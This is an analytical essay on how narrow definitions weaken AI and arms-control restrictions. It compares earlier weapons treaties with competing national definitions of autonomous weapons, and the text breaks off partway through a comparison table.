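# How narrow definitions weaken AI safety commitments and treaty proposals

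## What a definition does in a restriction

A restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) forbids certain systems or uses of them, or attaches duties to them. Governments write restrictions into treaties and laws, and AI companies write them into public commitments. Each restriction has a headline, such as "a ban on killer robots" or "safety testing for the most powerful models", and a *scope*, the set of systems, actors and events it applies to. The definitions of its key terms largely determine that scope. *Narrowing* occurs when the wording of a term makes a restriction cover much less than its headline suggests, whether or not the drafters intended it.

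In a 2017 document, the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This definition allowed the ministry to reject autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it had. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that so strict a definition fits very few systems and departs from the common understanding of the term. The ministry has since replaced the document and softened the definition.

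Governments have argued longest over such wording in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes a general framework with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon and room for the parties to add more. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a new rule.

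The CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), broadly weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, in December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). All CCW parties belong to the group, and other states, organisations and academics may attend. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

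Any new weapons treaty would add to international humanitarian law (IHL), which the International Committee of the Red Cross's *What is IHL* describes as rules that seek "for humanitarian reasons, to limit the effects of armed conflict". IHL requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only legitimate targets. A weapon outside a new treaty's definition would therefore still be subject to IHL, which is one reason some governments see little need for new rules.

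### The five parts of a restriction

The legal paper *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a rule's scope into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. Political scientists use a finer scheme, the Institutional Grammar. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) illustrates it with a rule under which an officer who observes or learns of a violation must fine the violator and report them to an authority. The scheme separates the actor (the officer), the acts (fining and reporting), the object (the violator) and the condition that triggers the duty. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) also codes the word that makes an act required or permitted, such as "must" or "may", and the penalty, called the "or else". A soft verb or a missing penalty also weakens a rule, but does not change its scope.

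For tracing the effect of definitions, five parts are enough: who is bound, which system, which act or event, under what conditions, and with what exceptions. Take an invented rule:

> No one may transfer an armed robot that can choose its own targets to a country in armed conflict, except for testing.

Each row below changes or adds a single word.

| Part | Original | Altered | What leaves the scope |
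|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | no one | no state | Private manufacturers and arms dealers |
| Which system | armed robot | armed aircraft | Ground vehicles, boats, gun turrets |
| Which act | transfer | sell | Gifts, loans and leases |
| What conditions | in armed conflict | in international armed conflict | Civil wars |
| What exceptions | for testing | for defence | Almost any transfer, since most buyers can call their purpose defensive |

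A newspaper could describe either version as a ban on sending killer robots to war zones, but the altered one lets a private company lease a ground robot to a government that is fighting rebels. The losses also compound, so if the five changes were independent and each left 70 percent of the cases in scope, together they would leave about 17 percent (0.7⁵).

The word "international" is a realistic example. In 2001 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) amended it to cover conflicts within a single state, and a government accepts that wider scope by joining the amendment.

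### "And" and "or"

Most definitions contain several conditions. A system falls under a *cumulative definition* only if it meets all of them, and under an *alternative definition* if it meets any one.

Suppose there are 100 systems, of which 40 meet condition A and 30 meet condition B. A definition that requires "A and B" covers at most 30 systems, and covers all 30 only if every system that meets B also meets A. If the two groups do not overlap, it covers none. A definition that requires "A or B" covers between 40 and 70. If the conditions are independent, 12 systems meet both and 58 meet at least one. Adding a third independent condition that half of the systems meet cuts the 12 to 6 if it is joined by "and", and raises the 58 to 79 if it is joined by "or".

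When a definition requires every condition to be met, adding a condition can never widen its scope, and leaves it unchanged only if everything already in scope meets the new condition. Lundgren and Wood make the general objection that each further requirement in a demanding definition of autonomous weapons excludes some class of system that plausibly belongs. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, points out that the adjective "lethal" excludes platforms that fire less-than-lethal ammunition, and that requiring "higher level" autonomy excludes the many human-supervised weapons that armed forces already have or are developing.

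One law may contain both kinds of definition. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The definition of a "serious incident" is alternative because a malfunction qualifies if it leads to any one of four kinds of harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. The definition of a "general-purpose AI model" is cumulative because a model must display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for integration into other systems.

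### Purpose, capability, exclusions and thresholds

Conditions also differ in what evidence shows whether they are met. Under a *purpose-based test*, a regulator looks at what someone designed or deployed a system to do. The AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the regulated party, although the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the stated purpose.

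Lundgren and Wood found odd results in a scholarly definition that covers only systems "deployed with the purpose of" exerting force. A missile-armed autonomous drone on a reconnaissance flight would not be an autonomous weapon, but it would become one in mid-air if its overseers switched it to a strike mission. A driverless car would be an autonomous weapon while an insurgent used it to ram the gates of a base.

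Under a *capability-based test*, only what the system can do matters. The US Department of Defense uses such a test when it defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. The drone meets this definition on every flight. But so do landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on enemy radar, which armies have had for decades. Lundgren and Wood add that, on a strict reading, the definition excludes a weapon with a temporary fault, because the weapon cannot select targets while the fault lasts. Their own definition therefore includes the words "if properly functioning".

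The choice of test also determines how a restriction is enforced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes prohibitions on a capability, on a use and on an outcome. Banning a capability implies evaluating systems beforehand, banning a use implies policing conduct, and banning an outcome implies incident reports and liability.

An *exclusion* takes out of scope something that the main definition would cover. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model ends by excluding models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Extra conditions usually narrow a rule, but in an exclusion they widen it, because they reduce what is excluded. The Act also excludes systems that providers place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The word "exclusively"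 prevents products that also have civilian customers from being excluded entirely. Comparable exclusions recur across the jurisdictions in the *Mapping* study.

When a property comes in degrees, drafters need a threshold. For AI models, the usual measure is training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, though the AI Act's legal definition covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". A computing cluster performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

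This is a fixed threshold. The Act also has a relative one, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A fixed number is easier to check, but it doesn't adjust as the technology advances. A relative threshold rises with the leading models, so a model can fall out of scope because others have overtaken it, even if it is no less capable than before.

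### What narrowing is not

A narrow term may be clear, whereas a vague one leaves readers unsure what it covers. Wyatt's example of vagueness is the word "task" in China's 2018 list of five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. A task could be one decision to use force, the acquisition of a target or an entire mission. Some legal systems have a remedy for vagueness. Schuett cites a 1926 ruling in which the US Supreme Court rejected laws so vague that people "must necessarily guess at" their meaning. A precise definition would pass that test even if it covered almost nothing.

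Other definitions suit their subject when they are drafted but later become outdated. Early rules for advanced models relied on the computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents this as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. Developers now gain much of a model's ability from later stages of training and from letting it reason for longer before it answers. Revision can close this kind of gap, but if the drafters know about it and keep the old measure anyway, the case starts to look like narrowing.

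Buzas (2017), in *Evading international law*, uses "evasion" for intentional compliance with the letter of the law that violates its purpose. Under the invented rule, a dealer who ships an armed robot whole breaks a clear prohibition, while one who openly ships it in three crates and declares each as spare parts evades it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies may similarly game thresholds or definitions in AI rules to lighten their regulatory burden. Narrowing happens earlier, while the parties are still choosing the words, and a party that gets the wording it wants may never need to evade the rule.

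A restriction can also be open about its limits. The 1963 nuclear test ban, whose text is in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, left underground explosions lawful unless their radioactive debris crossed a border. Its formal title makes clear that the ban is partial by naming the three places it covers, which are the atmosphere, outer space and under water. In the preamble the parties say they seek an end to all nuclear tests "for all time", and Article I expressly leaves room for a later treaty on underground ones.

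### Reasons for a narrow text

The test ban also shows a legitimate reason to leave things out of a definition. The negotiations lasted eight years, partly because verification posed difficult technical problems. A rule is of little use if nobody can tell whether a given case falls under it, and one of Schuett's requirements for a good legal definition is that people can apply each element with the information they typically have. This justifies leaving out what inspectors cannot detect, but not including a condition that is itself hard to observe, such as a weapon's grasp of "higher-level intent".

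Drafters may also narrow a definition to avoid restricting harmless systems. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, defined AI as software that uses any of a list of techniques and generates outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would classify almost all software as AI. The final Act dropped the list and instead requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Schuett considers excess coverage a legal defect, because EU law may not go further than its objectives require, and gives game-playing programs as an example of AI that needs no regulation. Avoiding excess coverage justifies a narrower definition only to the extent that the excluded systems are harmless.

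The last reason to narrow a definition is to win agreement. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to prevent a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, because the CCW works by consensus. Governments are unlikely to accept a ban that covers their existing landmines and missile interceptors, but they may sign one with a narrower definition. Whether that concession is worth making depends on what the ban still covers and whether the reluctant governments then accept it. Drafters could also accommodate these governments without a narrow definition. Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition, to which drafters add refinements for particular systems and purposes. A missile interceptor could then count as an autonomous weapon but face lighter rules than an armed drone that hunts people.

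## How definitions fared in earlier arms treaties

No treaty yet applies Lundgren and Wood's layered approach to autonomous weapons, but governments have long defined weapons in other ways. Five agreements made between 1980 and 2008 deal with incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Each defines its weapons by a different test, and later events show which weapons each definition covers.

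### Incendiary weapons

The 1980 Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits the use of incendiary weapons around civilians. It defines these as weapons "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons" and excludes munitions that may have "incidental incendiary effects, such as illuminants, tracers, smoke or signalling systems". Napalm, a jellied fuel made to burn whatever it lands on, clearly meets the definition, but white phosphorus generally does not.

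White phosphorus ignites in air, burns at about 815°C and gives off thick white smoke, so armies fire it to hide troops and to light up or mark targets. It also burns people, sometimes to the bone, and particles left in a wound can reignite when the bandage is removed. Human Rights Watch's *Uncontrolled Burn* (2026), which the campaign group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, calls the harm at least as horrific as that of traditional incendiary weapons. But the shells are designed mainly to produce smoke and light, so the law treats the fires they start as incidental.

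One such shell, the M825, bursts in the air and scatters 116 burning felt wedges over an area 125 to 250 metres across. Human Rights Watch verified that Israeli forces burst at least two white phosphorus shells over homes in Yohmor, Lebanon, on 3 March 2026, and that fires followed in at least two homes and a car (*Lebanon*, 2026). The Israeli military had ordered residents to leave that morning, and Human Rights Watch did not establish whether anyone was present or hurt. *Uncontrolled Burn* reports 22 incidents involving 33 white phosphorus munitions in southern Lebanon between March and May, which the researcher Ahmad Baydoun verified from videos and photographs. *Israel Using White Phosphorus Munitions Increasingly Often in Southern Lebanon* (Ditz, 2026) describes growing use in August, based on press reports.

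A wider definition would not have bound Israel, which never joined Protocol III. The protocol is also weaker on shells than on bombs. A party may fire incendiary shells at a military target within a concentration of civilians if the target is clearly separate from them and the party takes all feasible precautions. But for the protocol's 117 parties, the definition determines whether any of these limits apply to white phosphorus. Al-Monitor (2026) overlooked this gap when it reported that the protocol treats white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon.

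Matthew Aiesi, a US Army lawyer, argues in Lawfare's *The Jus in Bello of White Phosphorus* that the treaty's narrow definition of incendiary weapons is "not a loophole" but what states intended. The negotiating record supports him only in part, because some governments wanted the narrow text while others accepted it as a compromise. At a 1974 conference of government experts, some participants wanted to include white phosphorus because of the burns it causes, and the states that favoured a full ban on incendiary weapons later settled for less.

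The case for the exclusion is that armies have a legitimate need for smoke, and that IHL governs every use of white phosphorus anyway. *White Phosphorus and International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2023), by two other Army lawyers, concludes that the legality of each attack depends on its circumstances. But armies can produce smoke without white phosphorus. Human Rights Watch points to the Israeli-made M150 smoke shell, which can have the same effect with far less harm to civilians.

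*The "incendiary" effect of white phosphorous in counterinsurgency operations* offers a different reading, in which Protocol III applies whenever a weapon is used with the primary intent to burn. This would cover an army that fired white phosphorus at people to burn them. But this reading fits poorly with the protocol's text, which refers to what a weapon is *designed* for, and it would make a shell's legal status depend on the intent behind each firing, as the drone's did in Lundgren and Wood's example. According to Aiesi, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom avoid the problem by essentially treating white phosphorus as incendiary in their military manuals.

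Panama proposed in 2021 that incendiary weapons be defined by their effects on people, whatever their purpose. At the Review Conference in November 2026, a few CCW parties blocked even a proposal for dedicated talks on them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Israel's use of white phosphorus in Gaza, Lebanon violates international law*. In the separate talks on autonomous weapons, the chair has rejected a "primary function" test similar to the 1980 wording.

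### Blinding lasers

The CCW parties adopted Protocol IV in October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or "one of" several. The ban therefore covers a laser built mainly to disable gunsights and secondarily to blind soldiers. Protocol III's definition, which uses "primarily", leaves out weapons whose restricted function is secondary.

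The ban on blinding laser weapons also covers only permanent blindness, to the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. Article 4 sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes, so a soldier who lost one eye and kept normal sight in the other would not count as blind. Article 3 excludes blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are also lawful. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an earlier draft by the International Committee of the Red Cross would have outlawed blinding as a method of warfare, which would have covered blinding by any device.

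The narrower ban still affected real weapons. The Acronym Institute described rifle-sized lasers, about to enter large-scale production, that could blind people several kilometres away. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that in January 1995 the US delegation opposed any protocol because of the difficulties it would create for legitimate battlefield lasers. By September the Pentagon had adopted a policy against lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and the protocol the following month used the same phrase. This suggests that the narrow wording helped win American support.

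Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that the Pentagon had since cancelled several blinding laser programmes. It also warned that the line between dazzling and blinding lasers was "disconcertingly unclear", and that armies could easily use a weapon labelled a dazzler to blind. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers in significant numbers, but the definition is only part of the reason, since such a weapon offers a soldier little that a rifle does not. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) names Protocol IV as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the proposed ban would cover only weapons with all five listed characteristics, whereas the protocol covers any laser weapon with one forbidden function.

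### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers a whole class of substances and then lists what is allowed. The OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, publishes its text. Chemical weapons include all "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes are:

- industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful uses;
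- protection against chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

This rule is the *general purpose criterion*. It depends on intent, as Protocol III does, but it covers a toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose. The convention also requires that "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", which gives inspectors physical evidence of intent. Testing gas masks could plausibly explain a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes. Chemicals and the munitions that deliver them also count as chemical weapons "together or separately", so a dealer could not avoid the ban by shipping them separately.

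The convention's three schedules list chemicals for declaration and inspection, but they do not limit the ban. This mattered in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. No schedule listed the Novichoks, but the general purpose criterion still covered the agent because killing people is not a permitted purpose. In November 2019 the member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls.

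Even the longer list was incomplete. The OPCW found that the nerve agent used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on any schedule. The criterion covered this compound too. It could not prevent either attack, since inspections concentrate on listed chemicals, and Russia denied responsibility for both.

The lawyers who argue that Protocol III does not cover white phosphorus say the same of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their strongest reason is that white phosphorus injures by heat, while a toxic chemical must act on "life processes". They also argue that the shells are not "specifically designed" to poison and that the annexes do not list white phosphorus. These two arguments are weak, because a toxic chemical can be a chemical weapon without any munition, and OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms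 that the ban covers unlisted chemicals.

The weakest part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition is the permission for law enforcement, a term that the convention does not define. The permission could let police use any toxic chemical whose type and quantity suit the operation, or only riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects "disappear within a short time". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants held more than 800 hostages, and about 130 hostages died. In December 2021 the member states voted 85 to 10, with Russia against, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote came 19 years after the siege and did not change the convention's text.

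### Anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of injuring or killing. A year earlier, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had used almost the same words in a revised protocol on mines, but with "primarily" before "designed". The 1997 convention dropped that word, so it also covers a mine made chiefly for some other purpose if its design lets a person set it off.

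The Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, counts as an anti-personnel mine under the definition when it is set off by a tripwire, but not when a soldier fires it by hand through a cable. The words "presence" or "proximity" would also cover later technology, such as a mine Russia has used in Ukraine that detects footsteps with a seismic sensor, although Russia never joined the convention.

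The remaining dispute is over anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person walking past can set them off. The convention excludes mines designed for vehicles, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. Some parties consider the mines with sensitive fuses to be anti-personnel mines whatever their label, while others consider every anti-vehicle mine out of scope.

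The Mine Ban Treaty's wording left little room for reinterpretation, and governments that wanted anti-personnel mines stayed out or withdrew. During the final negotiations, the United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed with anti-tank mines, and it did not sign when the others refused. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice of withdrawal because they wanted the option of using anti-personnel mines against a Russian invasion.

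### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters smaller bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans munitions designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition that meets five conditions intended "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The table shows how these conditions apply to the Franco-Swedish BONUS shell and to a shell carrying Israeli-designed M85 bomblets.

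| Condition | BONUS | M85 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 2 | 49 |
| Each heavier than 4 kg | About 6.5 kg | About 0.3 kg |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target | Yes | No |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | No, a pyrotechnic fuse |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | No |

Some governments wanted the Convention on Cluster Munitions to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device or a low failure rate. The M85 would have been a strong candidate for exemption, since tests suggested that about 1 percent failed to explode. Surveys in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war found a rate nearer 10 percent. The final text therefore relies on five features that an engineer can check by opening a shell, and a munition that lacks any one of them is banned.

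BONUS submunitions search the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle without any further human decision, which makes them autonomous weapons under the US definition. This ability to find and attack targets could therefore bring a munition under one treaty, even though it helps exclude it from another.

### What separates the definitions

Protocol III and the Chemical Weapons Convention both depend on purpose, so purpose alone does not explain which definitions held. The treaties differ in what they cover by default. Protocol III excludes a munition unless its designers' main aim was burning, and the evidence of that aim comes largely from armies and manufacturers. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a toxic chemical unless the holder has a permitted purpose that fits the quantity held. Default coverage leaves less room for evasion, but only if the permissions are precise, as the dispute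 over law enforcement shows.

An exclusion also works better when a weapon can qualify only by losing the feature that causes the harm. A manufacturer can take a Claymore out of the mine ban by requiring a soldier to detonate it, which protects a passing farmer who might otherwise set it off. Protocol III's exclusion for smoke shells requires no such change, and a shell's burning felt wedges damage a house just as badly whatever the shell was designed for. The same M825 shell also falls outside the cluster convention, because its wedges are not explosive submunitions and a separate clause excludes munitions designed to dispense smoke.

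Five treaties are too few to isolate the effect of wording. No single government could block the negotiations that produced the mine and cluster munitions conventions, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The stricter definitions in those conventions may partly reflect which countries were willing to sign. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger evidence because all three countries joined it.

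The comparison applies only partly to software. The quantity rule works because a weapons programme needs more nerve agent than a laboratory does, but one copy of an AI model is enough for either a researcher or an attacker, and further copies cost almost nothing. In 2023 the OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared chemical stockpile, but no comparable inspection could show that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

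Covering a whole class by default also requires the class to have usable limits. Toxicity defines the class of chemicals, and their lawful uses fit into a list of four. A general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a program or help to plan an attack, and none of the five treaties had to separate permitted from forbidden uses across such a range. The definition of a mine avoids this problem because it depends only on what triggers the explosion, and drafters could apply a similar test to a weapon that runs on software. But a software update could let a whole fleet of drones attack without an operator's approval after inspectors had left, whereas each Claymore needs a tripwire before a passer-by can set it off.

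## How states define an autonomous weapon

International talks have not produced an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons by whether a person or the machine picks the target. China's definition, and one that the United Kingdom used for some years, depend instead on how advanced or uncontrollable the machine is, and they cover far fewer weapons.

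### China's five features

On 13 April 2018, at a meeting of the expert group in Geneva, China announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to back a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, asked the Chinese delegation what the protocol would cover. The delegation said it supported banning use, but not development or production.

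A few days earlier China had circulated a paper listing five features of LAWS. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks, records that China wanted all five in any definition. In its 2022 working paper, China used nearly the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- *Lethality*: the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
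- *Autonomy*: humans do not intervene or exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- *Impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop the operation once it has started.
- *Indiscriminate killing*: the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- *Evolution*: the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond "human expectations".

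In paragraph 12, China proposes a legal ban, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, for systems with "all of the five" features listed in paragraph 11, so a weapon that lacks any one of them would fall outside the ban. Paragraph 11 introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", but this open-ended wording would widen the ban only if some other feature could make a weapon unacceptable by itself, and China proposes no ban on that basis.

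Some of the five conditions each exclude nearly every weapon. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, points out in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) that no armed force seems to want a weapon it can never call off. She adds that an enemy could manipulate a weapon that keeps learning in combat by influencing what it learns.

A manufacturer could also easily avoid the termination condition, and so the ban, by adding a stop command, even if jamming or the speed of an attack would usually make the command useless. Such a command protects people far less than requiring a soldier to detonate the weapon, as with a Claymore.

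The condition on indiscriminate killing would also make a ban on use alone redundant. IHL already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, as both Kania and Wyatt observe, so any weapon that met all five conditions would already be unlawful to use. A treaty could add to IHL by providing for inspections or by banning development and production, but China ruled out such a ban in 2018.

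China's armed forces have used a much wider definition. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites their 2011 dictionary of military terms, which describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That definition covers any weapon with these capabilities, whether or not people can stop it or it can learn. Kania also notes that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day China's diplomats announced their support for a ban. The dictionary entry shows that China could have described these weapons more broadly, though the mismatch does not prove bad faith, because dictionaries and treaties serve different purposes.

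### Weapons in neither of China's classes

China's working paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These may be highly autonomous, but they are "always under human control", humans can suspend them at any time, and they comply with IHL. China would let each country set its own rules for them. Most combinations of features fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category.

Among lethal weapons, each of the other four features can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The proposed ban covers only the combination with all four. An acceptable weapon must be controllable, stoppable and discriminate, which leaves at most two combinations, one with evolution and one without. At least 13 combinations belong to neither class. Some of these are far-fetched, such as a weapon that a human controls throughout but cannot stop, but others describe weapons that armies already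 have or could build.

Some weapons also fall outside both classes when judged on human control alone. One class, on its most natural reading, covers weapons that no human controls at any point in the task, and the other covers weapons that humans control throughout. A drone fits neither if a soldier directs it to an area and it then loses radio contact and finds a target by itself, because a human controlled only part of the task.

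Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, is probably neither acceptable on China's terms nor covered by China's proposed ban. A loitering munition is a drone that can search an area and destroys itself when it strikes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. China's terms require that humans can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which they cannot do without a radio link. The ban would not cover the V2U either, because it selects targets instead of killing regardless of target, and the reports describe no ability to expand its own functions. However, *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on a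 drone, though Russia has come closest.

China might answer that its classes only mark the two ends of a scale. It wrote that they would not prevent further discussion of the definition, and it asked for more specific criteria on autonomy and evolution, but it has not supplied any. Its *Working paper* (2025) for that November's meeting of CCW parties supports continued talks and offers no new definition.

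### The American definition

The US defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets by itself. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" before "operator", but this does not change the definition's scope because the directive defines an operator as a person.

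On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

The directive's definition is broad partly because meeting it only triggers a review. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the Pentagon neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

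Some weapons meet the definition but are exempt from this senior review. The main example is a supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided it fires only at "materiel targets" (objects, not people). This resembles Lundgren and Wood's layered approach. The directive also covers non-lethal force, which China's definition leaves out. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms.

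The directive also requires a new senior review when developers add autonomy to an existing weapon, or when they change an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This addresses the problem of a drone fleet that becomes autonomous through a software update, but only within one government, which checks its own compliance.

A broad definition does not guarantee a strict rule. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need".

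The category of "semi-autonomous" weapons can also reduce what the directive's definition covers. These weapons need no senior review and engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples of a target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. *Just Security* describes a drone swarm sent to attack such a formation 20 minutes after aircraft spotted it. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the drones must search for them one by one, and it is unclear whether a human still selected those targets. More weapons count as semi-autonomous if the Pentagon reads "group" loosely.

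The exemption for these weapons also depends on purpose, since it applies if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, although in practice an operator decides whether to attack. Its capabilities make it look autonomous, but its users can field it as semi-autonomous. However, the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon in an autonomous role, or modify it for one, without the required approval.

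### The British, Russian and ICRC definitions

Since at least 2011, the United Kingdom's definition of an autonomous system has required that the machine understand "higher-level intent and direction". The ministry added at the time that a system's individual actions "may not be" predictable. Wyatt argues that this definition comes close to requiring general intelligence. He thinks it very unlikely that any state would accept a weapon it could not predict, and he finds that the definition excludes the weapons armies are developing.

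In a 2018 paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, Russia said that a definition of autonomous weapons should take account of future weapons and mean the same thing to scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It also warned against "hasty decisions". The definition Russia has put forward in the talks covers a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator.

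Each of Russia's conditions excludes a large group of weapons. A loitering munition is ordnance, so the definition excludes it even if no human ever chooses its targets, though it could cover a reusable drone that drops bombs with the same autonomy. The condition that a weapon operate without "any involvement" of an operator is stricter still, because someone who only watches a screen and can press a stop button is arguably involved.

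The ICRC's definition covers weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It is based on what Wyatt calls critical functions, such as selecting, tracking and attacking targets, rather than the machine's intelligence. Because a mine responds to whoever steps on it, the ICRC treats mines as simple autonomous weapons. It proposes banning only weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people, and limiting the use of the rest.

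### Five weapons under five definitions

The differences are easiest to see on particular weapons:

- A *homing missile* steers itself to a tank that a soldier selected before firing.
- A *radar-hunting loitering munition*, such as Israel's Harpy, searches for enemy radar signals and attacks their source.
- An *air-defence battery in automatic mode* detects incoming missiles and fires at them while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships works this way.
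- A *drone with terminal guidance* flies the last stretch by itself, even without a radio signal, towards a target its pilot selected. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could do this.
- An *AI target-recommendation tool* analyses sensor data and suggests targets, and a person approves each strike.

The table gives the words that decide each case. The Chinese column is based on the ban China proposed in 2022, and the British column is based on the definition the ministry has since replaced.

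| Weapon | China | UK | US | Russia | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | Not covered: "indiscriminate killing" | Not covered: "higher-level intent" | Not covered: an operator "selected" the target | Not covered: "other than ordnance" | Not covered: "without human intervention" |
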